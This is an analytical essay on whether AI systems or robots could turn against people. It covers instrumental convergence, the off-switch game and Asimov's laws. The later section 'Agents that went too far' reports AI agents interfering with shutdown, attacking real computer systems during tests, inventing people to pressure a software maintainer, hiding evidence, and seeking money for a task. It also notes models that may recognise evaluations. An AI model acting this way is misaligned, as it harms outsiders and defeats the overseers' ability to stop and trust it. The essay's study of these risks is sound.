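Zador and LeCun rely heavily on the fact that AI systems never went through natural selection, but Bryson and Kime mention an exception. In 1990 the biologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a system that develops programs by making them compete for computer resources such as processing time. Programs that got more resources left more copies, so Tierra favoured the pursuit of resources much as nature does. Most AI developers do not use selection in this way, but engineers can choose to, and a machine produced that way might well have something like a survival instinct.

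A language model can pick up human patterns of behaviour without evolving, because its developers train it on human writing, which is full of ambition, resentment and fear of death. Bryson and Kime's warning still applies, because a model that writes about wanting power may be doing no more than a computer programmed to print those words. Such statements matter more when people connect the model to tools and let it act on the text it produces.

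Developers now routinely build AI systems that pursue goals in the everyday sense, which has dated one of Brooks's arguments. He wrote the best-known popular version of the case against fear in November 2014, and Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) reprints it. He argued that deep learning could teach a machine to recognise a cat but did nothing to give it intent or overarching goals. Today's AI agents do more than classify what people show them. A user gives an agent a task, and the agent divides it into steps, carries them out and tries something else when a step fails. The goal still comes from the user, as LeCun would point out, and it does not imply a desire to dominate.

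Shermer adds that a computer could not want anything without emotions. That depends on what "want" means. A chess program has no feelings about winning, but it still takes its opponent's queen whenever that improves its position, and the effect on the opponent is the same as if it had feelings.

### The internet worm

Bryson and Kime give the best example of harm without a motive. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, onto the early internet. He wanted it to run on as many computers as possible, but a mistake in the code made it copy itself repeatedly on the same machine until the copies left no processing time for anything else. It disabled many computers around the world. Bryson and Kime write that the worm no more intended to stop other programs than a bomb intends to destroy a city.

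They use the worm to show that fear of a machine's motives is misdirected. The ambition in the story was Morris's, and they compare his wish to see his creation spread to the ambitions parents have for their children. They conclude that the danger of AI, like that of factories, weapons and political systems, is that the people in charge will misuse it "either through carelessness or malevolence". Bryson later helped write the British principles of robotics, which also put responsibility on people.

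The worm supports their claim about motives, but it also shows that a machine without a motive can still do harm. A short program with no goals, intelligence or ill will put computers out of action across the world. Other sceptics have dismissed a revolt while describing similar dangers from machines that have no motives. In *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (Sherman, 2015), a set of expert statements collected for Fortune, the computer scientist Michael Littman calls it unrealistic to expect computers to wake up and turn on people. In the same statement, he worries about trading programs that crash the economy and power grids that overreact to fluctuations and cut off large numbers of people.

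### Whether intelligence brings kindness

Some sceptics go further and suggest that clever machines would tend to behave well. In his email on the University of Memphis page, Sloman said he expected that the more intelligent machines were, the less they would commit the cruelties that people commit out of religious intolerance, nationalism, racism, greed or sadism. He wrote that they would "have far better goals to pursue".

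Part of this is persuasive, because a robot with no religion will not persecute anyone over religion unless its owner tells it to. But Sloman's "better goals" would need a source, and if intelligence does not supply goals, as the argument against ambition holds, then it will not make a machine kind any more than it will make one want power. Sloman also suggested that any method of educating people so that they no longer become monsters should work on machines with humanlike minds. That answer relies on upbringing instead of intelligence, and Sloman did not claim that anyone had found such a method.

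Brooks (2017) makes a related mistake in an essay on errors in predicting AI. He considers a well-known thought experiment about a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips, and which converts everything within reach into them. He says such a machine could never exist, because a program clever enough to subvert human society to reach a goal humans had set would also understand the trouble it was causing them.

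The machine probably would understand, but a confidence trickster also understands his victims and uses what he knows against them. Brooks's argument requires that this understanding change what the machine does. For that, the machine would need a goal of sparing people trouble, which someone would have to give it. People who think a machine could have harmful goals without malice start from this gap in his argument.

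### How far away capable machines are

Much of Brooks's confidence comes from his sense of how hard robotics is. In the 2014 essay he described the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner made by iRobot, which he co-founded, as perhaps the most independent robot then in use. It finds its way around rearranged furniture, detects stairs and circles over a spot until its sensors register no more dirt. It has no concept of people and treats a person it is about to bump like any other obstacle. Baxter, a factory robot from Brooks's next company, stops and backs away when it hits somebody, but it cannot connect the person in its way with the person who trains it. Machines like these cannot bear a grudge against humanity because they have no concept of it.

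In an essay reprinted by Robohub, Brooks wrote that a successful malevolent machine would need a direct understanding of the world, hands or other tools that could outdo people's, and an understanding of humans deep enough to outwit them. He thought this would most likely take centuries. With spectacular luck, he wrote, thirty years of work might produce AI with the intentionality of a lizard. He later told the writer Martin Ford that nothing yet was anywhere near as good as an insect.

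Brooks's own evidence should have made him less sure of his forecast of "centuries". He cited a study of 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when AI would reach human level. Experts had done no better than other people, and a large share of the forecasts put the date 15 to 25 years ahead. Brooks concluded that everyone was guessing, which would make his own forecast a guess too.

Machines have since met some of the markers Brooks set. In 2017 he wrote that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student who had been learning to program for a month. Programs now write, test and repair working software. In 2014 he thought nobody was really trying to connect a machine's general knowledge to a robot's body, because the technical difficulties were enormous. Companies now use language models to run robots. These models can also describe in detail what people want, fear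 and believe, which is much of the knowledge about humans that the Roomba lacked.

Brooks has conceded only a little. In January 2025 he denied that AI was about to end coding jobs or replace scientists, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) admits that he had "no idea" language models would be the next big thing in AI, although he had predicted in 2018 that some big thing would arrive no earlier than 2023. He also credits coding assistants with real progress, in what he calls a narrow field.

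Brooks has not changed his position on robots. The scorecard predicts that robot hands will remain "pathetic" next to human ones beyond 2036, and lists things current humanoid robots cannot do, such as getting up after a fall or recharging themselves. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from the summer of 2026, keeps 2048 as the earliest date for a robot that seems as intelligent and faithful as a dog. The earliest date for a robot with any real idea of its own existence, or with a six-year-old's understanding of other people, is 2050. These dates are lower limits, so they are consistent with his earlier talk of centuries but do not depend on it.

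Brooks's general reason is that people confuse different speeds. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), he estimates that a research idea usually takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically takes another twenty years or more to spread widely, hardware takes longer, and reshaping an economy takes over fifty years. When a reader suggested that AI was shortening these cycles, Brooks replied that people had made the same mistake about every technology in his examples.

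This is a good argument about robots, which somebody has to manufacture, sell and repair, but it is weaker for software. Brooks's twenty years are mostly the time businesses take to change their habits, and harmful software can spread without that change. The worm spread across the internet within a day. Brooks also lists "other tools" as an alternative to hands among the things a malevolent machine would need, and a program that can operate computers already has some. The claim that capable machines are far off is therefore still a good reason to doubt a revolt of robots with bodies, but AI progress has badly weakened it as a claim about AI in general.

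In the 2017 essay, Brooks imagines handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton, who sees it shine, play music and display his own book. Newton has no idea how it works, so he can't tell what it can't do, and he might suppose that it could turn lead into gold or run forever without charging. Brooks argues that people who discuss a far-off superintelligence are in the same position and tend to credit it with unlimited powers. He is right that such claims are impossible to refute, but the same ignorance makes it impossible to promise that the machine will be harmless.

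### Whether engineers will catch the faults

Other sceptics accept that something might go wrong but trust people to deal with it. In Sherman's collection of expert views, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research expected developers to be "very proactive" in how they put AI to use, and Jeff Hawkins, co-founder of the AI company Numenta, thought people could easily change direction if new threats to humanity's existence appeared.

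LeCun made the case more fully in a 2019 online debate with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. LeCun said that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. If it behaved badly, they could add restrictions, much as laws and education restrain people. A machine would also be vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus with no intelligence can kill a human. People could also build a second machine solely to stop the first, he argued, and it would win if it had similar computing power because specialised machines always beat general ones.

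That last premise is weaker now. General-purpose language models have replaced many specialised programs for translating, summarising and answering questions, so nobody can count on the specialist to win. The rest of LeCun's list describes what sensible people would do, but people don't always act sensibly. Even capable people make mistakes, as Morris did, and a single error in his program was enough to cause harm.

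Bryson and Kime say that people should neither fear an AI system's motives nor trust its common sense. They say humans should audit it regularly, and programs of a very different design might also monitor it, as was already standard for the software on crewed space flights. Their example of good practice is a credit card company that uses machine learning to spot stolen cards. The program only flags an unusual purchase, and a member of staff then phones the customer, so nobody is arrested because of the flag alone.

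This arrangement works as long as there are enough staff to make the decisions. On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark signal as a stop sign, but they sometimes request confirmation from a human. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and sent so many requests that replies were delayed, and stationary taxis blocked junctions. Three days later Waymo explained the problem and promised an update that would let the cars proceed more decisively. The engineers noticed the fault and began correcting it, as the optimists would predict, but only after taxis had blocked the streets. Brooks suspects that the company's remedy is to remove a safety check.

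Switching a robot off safely can also be difficult. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but a humanoid balancing on two legs may fall on someone nearby if its power is cut. Brooks's company had a milder form of this problem with Baxter, whose heavy arms could have dropped onto a worker, and solved it with a circuit that made the unpowered motors act as brakes. Brooks says nobody has yet invented an equivalent for walking robots.

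Brooks is now more concerned with control than he was in 2014, when he called worrying about intentionally evil AI "an immense waste of time". He still doesn't expect evil machines, but he thinks developers cannot safely release language models as they come out of training, because the models produce text that sounds like an answer whether or not it is true. ChatGPT once gave him detailed instructions that relied on nonexistent functions in Apple's software, and he found out only when his program would not build. He expects companies to compete over mechanisms that keep such models "boxed in", and says those mechanisms have not been invented for most applications.

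## The case that machines could be dangerous without malice

Brooks worries that a language model could do something other than what its user wanted, even without being evil. In 1960, when programs had only just begun to learn, Norbert Wiener described a more serious form of the same problem. Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

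Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the idea that a machine can do nothing its programmer has not put into it. A program that learned to play draughts could already beat the man who wrote it. His main example is a machine that learns to plan wars by playing war games, using a definition of winning that people give it. If that definition differs from what the country wants, Wiener warned, the machine may find a plan that wins on points but sacrifices everything the country cares about, including its survival. The machine would be following its rule, not being disloyal, like the enchanted broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which Wiener also mentions.

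Speed makes such a mistake much worse. Someone who sees a slow machine going wrong can stop it and correct the rule, but with a fast machine the correction may come too late. Wiener therefore thought people should be sure in advance that "the purpose put into the machine" was the one they really wanted. He also thought that the more intelligent a servant is, the less completely it will obey, yet Asimov's robots are supposed to be both intelligent and obedient.

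### Goals that help with almost anything

Wiener's war machine has a badly chosen purpose, but in 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a harmless purpose could cause trouble too. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* begins with a robot built to play chess. Without careful design, he wrote, it would resist being turned off, break into other computers to copy itself, and acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety, all because these actions would help it win. By "drives" he meant tendencies that a goal-seeking system will have unless its designers counteract them.

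Self-preservation is the drive that matters most to the argument about robots. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) restates Omohundro's reasoning that even a robot completely indifferent between life and death must avoid death if dying would stop it from reaching its goal. Survival is then an instrumental goal, one that a machine pursues because it helps with something else.

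The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, turned these ideas into two general claims in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012):

- The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom's famous example is the paper-clip machine, which Brooks thought could never exist.
- The instrumental convergence thesis holds that a few intermediate goals are useful for a very wide range of final goals, so machines with quite different aims would tend to pursue them. Bostrom's list includes staying in operation, keeping one's final goal unchanged, becoming more capable and acquiring resources.

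Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is close to Zador and LeCun's premise that intelligence doesn't supply goals, and he could accept their conclusion that machines have no urge to dominate. But he expects trouble from whatever goal people give the machine, because power is useful for so many goals.

Neither thesis predicts what machines will do. Orthogonality is about which minds are possible, and Bostrom's paper-clip machine may be possible even if no one ever builds it. Instrumental convergence gives a machine a reason to seek resources or avoid being switched off, but it may be a very weak one. A machine with a five-minute task has little use for a fortune, and one that doesn't plan ahead won't take into account that a fortune would help.

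### The coffee robot

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, summarized the argument that a machine has reason to protect itself in order to complete its task when he wrote that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

Suppose a robot assigns a value of 1 to delivering a cup of coffee and 0 to everything else. There is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way, and otherwise it always succeeds. If the robot leaves its off switch alone, the expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If it disables the switch first, the expected value is 1. A robot that picks the option with the highest expected value will therefore disable the switch, even if doing so carries a risk of spilling the coffee, as long as that risk is below 10%.

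The person's reason for reaching for the switch doesn't change the robot's calculation. He may be bored, or he may be trying to stop the robot from running over a child. The child's safety doesn't affect the calculation because nobody included it in the robot's goal.

The robot would try to stay on only so that it could deliver the coffee, not because it has a survival instinct like the one evolution gave animals. Once the coffee is on the table, it gains nothing by staying on, and if it could deliver a cup by destroying itself, it would. The argument doesn't depend on an evolved instinct, so the sceptics' evidence about elephants and testosterone doesn't refute it.

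The argument does depend on demanding assumptions about the robot. It has to know that the switch exists, predict what will happen if someone uses it, and be able to disable it. A Roomba meets none of these conditions. The robot's only goal also has to be coffee, and LeCun replied to Russell in their 2019 debate that no sensible designer would build such a machine. In this example, a penalty of more than 0.1 for tampering with the switch would remove the robot's incentive to disable it.

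Russell's side would reply that the robot still gains from anything else that keeps people away from the switch. It could lock the kitchen door, take a route nobody else uses, or tell the person the coffee is already on the table. A designer can forbid each of these only after thinking of it. LeCun's plan of correcting mistakes as they appear works only while the machine lets people correct it, which is why people who worry about instrumental goals pay so much attention to the off switch.

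### A robot that gains by deferring

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, looked for a way to make a robot leave its off switch alone without a rule against touching it. They proposed a robot that serves a human's wishes but is uncertain what those wishes are. When the human reaches for the switch, the robot can treat this as evidence that it was about to do something she would not like.

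"The Off-Switch Game" models the situation as a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The human knows how good or bad the action would be for her, while the robot has only a belief about this.

Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that switching off is worth 0.

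| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = +2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tell the human and wait | +10, since she lets it act | 0, since she switches it off | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6 |

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting at once, because the human blocks the bad action and allows the good one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot serving a perfectly rational human never loses by waiting, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. The coffee robot gains nothing by waiting, because it takes its goal as settled and so can learn nothing from the person at the switch, whom it treats only as a hazard that might stop it on the way.

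The result weakens when the human makes mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which beats acting at once only if *e* is below 0.4. That threshold is also the robot's chance of being wrong. With these payoffs, a robot that is 95% sure of its action will wait only for a human who errs less than 5% of the time. So a robot has less reason to accept correction as it becomes more confident, whether or not its confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a subtler model, in which the human mostly errs when little is at stake, and find the same trade-off.

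A robot should sometimes ignore a human. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the child an off switch. But a robot that mistook competent adults for toddlers would be dangerous by the same reasoning. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the game so that chance determines the value of the robot's action, the human knows that value, and the robot has only a belief about it. The designers have to supply that belief. If they make the robot too sure of itself, people will struggle to correct it, and if they make it too unsure, it will be of little use. The loss of usefulness is larger for a robot with more actions to choose from.

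The model also has a gap, which its inventors acknowledge. It assumes that the robot can learn what the human wants only from her choice. A robot with other ways of learning might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

### Why this danger does not lead back to Asimov

Many of the people who most fear danger from a machine's goals have argued against the obvious remedy, which is to give it the goal of not hurting people. In 2004 the Singularity Institute ran a campaign called "3 Laws Unsafe", timed for the release of the film *I, Robot*. Anissimov's essay about the gap between a set of statements and a mind that believes them was part of this campaign. The film's plot supports the institute's point, since the villain is a central computer that obeys the laws and concludes that people are a danger to themselves and that it must take control to protect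 them.

By Wiener's reasoning, the First Law is another purpose put into a machine. It forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, so the robot's task never ends. People smoke, drive and climb mountains, and a capable robot could always do more to stop them.

The First Law can also require a robot to refuse to shut down. Asimov's robots normally have to obey a shutdown order, but the First Law outranks that order if the robot expects someone to get hurt while it is off. The robot is then like the overconfident robot in the off-switch game, sure that it knows better than the human what will cause harm. Asimov meant the law as a safety feature, but it would give the robot a reason to resist correction in just the cases where it had misjudged the danger.

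Louie Helm, then deputy director of MIRI, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel raised further objections to Asimov's laws when the website io9 interviewed them in 2014. Helm objected that the laws restrain a robot from acting on its own aims. A machine much cleverer than the people who wrote its rules would probably find a way around them. He thought designers should build a robot whose aims need no restraining. Goertzel thought Asimov had designed the laws to fail in interesting ways, because that made the stories good. He also pointed out that the laws' wording is ambiguous, so their effect depends on the mind that interprets them.

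Goertzel is only partly an ally of the institute. He rejected the laws, but in 2010 he had published an essay against what he called the institute's "scary idea", that an advanced AI will almost certainly destroy humanity unless someone has proved it safe.

Helm's objection applies mainly to machines that can outthink their designers. A warehouse robot that has to stop when a person steps in front of it will not look for a loophole, so a crude rule may work very well. The institute also had no finished alternative. Anissimov wanted a machine that cares about humanity from the start, but its designers would have to work out what caring involves, and they could get that wrong too. The off-switch game partly avoids this problem because the robot learns what people want from the people themselves, but the designers must still give it the right degree of uncertainty.

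### Agents that went too far

Until 2025, critics could fairly say that nobody had seen a machine behave as Omohundro predicted. In 2025 and 2026, machines did behave that way, though they were software agents, not robots.

In 2025 Palisade Research, an American non-profit, gave language models maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown to keep working, in some runs despite instructions to allow it. Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, repeated the test but told the models more clearly that shutdown took priority over the problems, and the interference disappeared. Palisade later found models that sometimes interfered despite explicit instructions not to. These agents did roughly what Russell's coffee robot does, but at least some of them did it because their instructions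 conflicted.

The cases of 2026 involved real victims. In one, a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used piece of software rejected a change that an autonomous agent had proposed, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse his decision. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes the case as a warning sign.

Anthropic also found that its own models had broken into other organisations' computers, and it describes four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September. All happened during tests in which a model had to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. The instructions said there was no internet access, but the test setup had connected the models to the internet by mistake. They attacked real systems during runs of about 10 to 34 hours.

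Anthropic found no motive beyond the exercise the models had been set, and none of the models tried to coordinate with other agents or hide what it had done. Anthropic did find recklessness, where a model kept trying to solve its task even when this could do harm, and biased reasoning, where it interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. The worst case involved a model called Claude Mythos 5, which needed a phone number to open an account and looked for money to pay for one. This is a small example of instrumental convergence, because no one had given the model the goal of getting money and it sought money only as a step toward its assigned task.

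The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it shared a name with the fictional target. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it worked out that the systems were real, but that may have been luck, since it usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran the episode.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a separate incident in its own tests in July. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts at a hacking exercise by seven models. In ten of the attempts, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine involved Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious attempt, the agent tried to get malicious code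 into a real software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence that anyone came to harm.

UK AISI explains the motive much as Anthropic does. It regards the deception as a by-product, because the agent was only trying to complete its task and nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The two investigations differ on concealment because the events differed. When someone publicly challenged the agent in the British case, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise. People might take hiding evidence as a sign of malice, but an agent can also do it merely because it helps finish a job.

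UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) examines how far the model was at fault. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues report the full study in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They replayed the attack on the software project in a simulation, adding more and more information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, even with sixteen such additions. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that going ahead would harm a real person.

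Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer was fictional were often bad, and all the bad ones favoured continuing. For example, it argued that a proper exercise would never require an attack on a stranger, so the stranger must be part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and think the likely motivation is finishing the task, though they say this is hard to establish. Brooks had argued that a machine clever enough to do great damage would understand the trouble it was causing. Mythos 5 could state the harm correctly when asked and still carry on, so at least in this case, understanding the harm didn't change its behaviour.

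None of these agents had a body, but their behavior is relevant to robots because companies now use language models to run robots. The incidents show how such models can behave on long, difficult tasks, but not how often a robot would do something similar in a kitchen or a hospital, where the tasks are different and people can see what the machine is doing.

### Engineering faults or something more

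A sceptic can reasonably answer that people set up the tests badly. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, a short commentary from a technology analyst firm, argues that the models don't necessarily go rogue on their own, because such tests create a path for an attack. It recommends restricting internet access as the first line of defence. Anthropic at first took a similar view of its own incidents. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated them as closer to operational failures than to model failures.

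The facts partly support this. Both organisations had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. Anthropic says that the immediate cause was a configuration error and that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet. In the British tests the internet connection was deliberate, no instruction told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs faulty instructions made the exercise look impossible by permitted means. The organisations that ran the tests therefore share the blame for the incidents.

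But the same is true of a burglar who keeps going after seeing the family photographs. In September Anthropic withdrew its July interpretation because it no longer thought the models' stated belief that they were in a simulation could explain their actions. UK AISI also points out that some agents attacked outsiders even in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

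"Engineering fault" can therefore mean a fault in the test or a fault in the trained model. Wiener would have called the second an engineering fault too, since he complained that people put the wrong purpose into the machine. The useful disagreement is over whether ordinary corrections will keep working as models improve.

If the set-up was to blame, correcting the model's information should stop the behaviour. It largely did for Opus 4.7, which was much less likely to proceed after hints that the attack was unauthorised. For Mythos 5, information about the maintainer made no difference. When Järviniemi and colleagues also explicitly told it not to attack, it went ahead in only 3 of 25 replays. The sceptics' case is helped by the fact that a clear prohibition usually worked, but we would expect a person told not to attack a stranger to comply every time.

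The behaviour has appeared in more than one test and in models from more than one company, so a single faulty test does not explain it. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while none of the other six did so in more than 8%. All the exercises involved hacking, however, and the behaviour is not inevitable, since two of the models never attempted such an attack.

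The trend matters more than any single figure. If instrumental goals come with capability, more capable models should pursue them more often unless training prevents it. If the behaviour is an ordinary defect, developers should be able to remove it while making models more capable. OpenAI's newer models attacked outsiders more often than its older ones, but GPT-6 Astra usually wrote in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its score may not predict what it would do on the real internet. Anthropic's results look like a defect that was repaired, since the rate fell sharply after Mythos 5. The company thinks it was a mistake to leave out some training exercises that reward a model for giving up when it can't finish a task legitimately, and an experimental version with more of these exercises showed less biased reasoning.

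However, the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested, whereas Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at recognising a test. Low rates among models that don't suspect a test would be good evidence for the sceptics. If agents with unrelated tasks and clear instructions to accept being stopped still gathered resources or interfered with attempts to stop them, that would count against the sceptics. The incidents of 2026 don't go that far, because in each one the agent was still working on the exercise people had given it.

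## The case that Asimov's laws could not work in a real robot

Whether the First Law would make a robot resist shutdown matters only if someone can build the law into a robot. McCauley, who thought the fear of robots was unfounded but still wanted safeguards, emailed other researchers to ask whether this was possible. He had concluded from Asimov's essays that Asimov fully expected future robots to have the laws, and he wondered whether Asimov had a point. In his email, he explained that Asimov pictured the laws as mathematics rather than sentences, built so deep into a robot's brain that the robot could not break them.

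McCauley wrote to a handful of people he had met or whose papers he knew, and almost all of them answered. The University of Memphis page reproduces five replies, which he discussed in a 2007 paper. He called the responses unscientific, and five emails can't show what roboticists in general believed. Some of the reasons they give concern what robots could not do at the time, and others would apply to any robot, however advanced.

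### What robots could not do in 2007

Doug Blank, a computer scientist at Bryn Mawr College, argued that most robots could not recognize a person, even though "human" is the easiest concept in the laws. A robot would also have to understand harm, intentions and self-preservation. Then it would have to predict the result of an action and decide whether that would break a law.

James Kuffner, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, asked how anyone could encode "come to harm" in a digital computer, which deals only with logical and numerical problems. In *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, Singer (2009) quotes the roboticist Daniel Wilson making the same complaint about the laws: "they are in English. How the heck do you program that?" Singer also quotes Brooks, who said his company's robots did not follow the laws because he could not build the laws into them.

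These objections were sound for the robots of the day. A Roomba treats a person like any other obstacle, so it could not apply the First Law. But the objections were to the technology, which has since changed. Driverless taxis now detect pedestrians, and language models can read rules in English, though they may not follow them.

Another of Blank's arguments has held up better. He thought that a robot clever enough to understand the laws would probably not run on simple rules. Its behaviour would emerge from many lower-level systems, and it would follow a spoken rule about as well as people do. Engineers could not wire the rule into the hardware either, because they would not know which of the millions of neurons to adjust. Surgeons can't operate on people's brains to stop them breaking the law for the same reason.

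This fairly describes language models, whose behaviour developers train rather than write line by line. Mythos 5, for example, occasionally attacked even after researchers explicitly told it not to. Asimov imagined laws that a robot physically could not break, and nobody knows how to build such a law into a language model.

Maja Matarić of the University of Southern California told McCauley that every roboticist knew the laws but no robotics textbook included them. She wrote that safety software is complex, spread across the whole system, and hard to divide into a hierarchy of rules. *Motor Schema-Based Mobile Robot Navigation*, a 1989 paper by Ronald Arkin, describes an example, a robot steered by several processes that ran at once and contributed independently to its movement. Engineers can still add an emergency stop that overrides everything else, but a stop button is much simpler than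 a ranking of all a robot's duties. Matarić added that the spirit of the laws was "very much alive and well", since safety is a priority in any robot that deals with people.

### Consequences that no robot can fully predict

David Bourne, a robotics scientist at Carnegie Mellon, raised a problem that better hardware will not solve. A robot can follow an instruction as any computer does, but nobody can be certain that the instruction won't drive it through a human being. Bourne thought a robot should look before it moves its arm, but it may miss the danger, and looking is itself an action that could have consequences. The robot would then have to check whether it was safe to check, and so on without end.

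People can't foresee everything, but they still take reasonable care. Bourne's argument therefore limits the First Law to harm that the robot has reason to expect, but does not rule the law out. Asimov saw this limit too. According to Clarke, a character in Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun* accuses roboticists of fraud for leaving out the words "to its knowledge". One robot puts a chemical in a glass of milk on a human's orders, a second robot serves the milk, and the person who drinks it dies, though neither robot knowingly hurt anyone. A murderer can get around the First Law by dividing the job between robots that each know only part of the plan.

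Bourne also disliked the Third Law, because it lets a careless order destroy the robot. People make many mistakes when they program machines, so most robots reject commands to move faster or push harder than their design allows. Bourne agreed with this practice, which puts the robot's protection above obedience, the reverse of Asimov's ranking.

### What counts as harm, and who counts as human

Clarke, an Australian information technology consultant, published his analysis of the laws in two parts in 1993 and 1994. He read Asimov's stories as an engineering thought experiment, in which Asimov set rules and then imagined robots applying them in many situations. Clarke sorted the results by what went wrong, to find out whether such rules could reliably control a real machine.

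Some of the failures come from ordinary words. In one story, a man orders a robot to pull a bar toward itself "firmly". The robot is far stronger than he is, so it bends the bar and ruins an expensive experiment. A modern language model would probably ask how firmly, or guess correctly, so this problem has become smaller.

"Harm" is more difficult. The robot in "Liar!" can read minds and knows that the truth will hurt people's feelings, so it tells them what they want to hear. Sloman pointed out in his email that a parent may scold a child fiercely, or hold the child back from something dangerous, while the same treatment from a stranger might count as harm. An action can also help one person and hurt another, or hurt someone now but help them in the long run. Sloman noted that utilitarian philosophers, who judge actions by their effects on everyone's wellbeing, ran into these conflicts centuries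 ago. A robot that understood English perfectly would still face them, because fluent English speakers disagree about them.

Whoever defines "human" controls whom the First Law protects, even if the robot applies the definition perfectly. Clarke notes that a designer could tell a robot to recognise humans by skin colour, height or accent. Singer describes an Asimov story in which robots recognise only one group of people as human and commit genocide without breaking the law. In another story, robots deciding whose orders to obey judge people by mind, character and knowledge instead of shape, and conclude that they themselves are the fittest humans available.

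Obedience also causes trouble. Two people may give a robot contradictory orders, and an order may come from a child, a criminal or a well-meaning person who does not understand the consequences. Somebody could threaten suicide unless the robot injures a third person. Clarke also describes an intruder who orders a robot guard to wait. Asimov never explained whether a waiting robot still has to prevent harm. If it doesn't, the intruder can walk past it and attack anyone.

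### The robot that ran in circles

The most famous failure of the laws in Asimov's fiction doesn't depend on the meaning of any word. In *Runaround* (Asimov, 1942), two engineers, Powell and Donovan, are sent to reopen a mining station on Mercury. The equipment that protects them from the sun is failing, and they need selenium to repair it. Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to a pool of selenium seventeen miles away. Five hours later Speedy has not returned, and radio signals show that he is circling the pool. When the engineers reach him, he is staggering as if drunk and quoting Gilbert and Sullivan.

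Powell works out what has happened. In these stories, each law acts on the robot's brain with a certain strength, which Asimov calls a potential. Donovan had casually told Speedy to fetch the selenium, so the Second Law was acting weakly. Speedy was as expensive as a battleship, so his makers had strengthened the Third Law to protect him. A danger near the pool increases as he approaches, and he circles the pool at the distance where the order driving him forward balances the danger driving him back.

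Let *r* be Speedy's distance from the pool, in any unit. Suppose the order pulls him toward the pool with a constant strength of 1, and the danger pushes him away with a strength of 100/*r*².

| Distance from the pool | Pull of the order | Push of the danger | What Speedy does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.25 | Moves closer |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | Stays at this distance |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | Backs away |

Wherever Speedy starts, he ends up 10 units from the pool. The two forces fix only his distance from the pool, so he is free to move around it in a circle.

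A more urgent order would have made the circle smaller. If the order has strength *w*, the forces balance when *w* = 100/*r*², so *r* = 10/√*w*. An order four times as strong brings Speedy in to 5 units, and one a hundred times as strong brings him to 1. More danger would have made the circle larger. If the push is 400/*r*² and the order has strength 1, he circles at 20. In the story, the engineers put a corrosive chemical in his path to drive him away from the pool, but he only settles into a new route. Finally Powell walks out into the deadly sunlight, and Speedy comes to rescue him because the First Law outweighs the other two.

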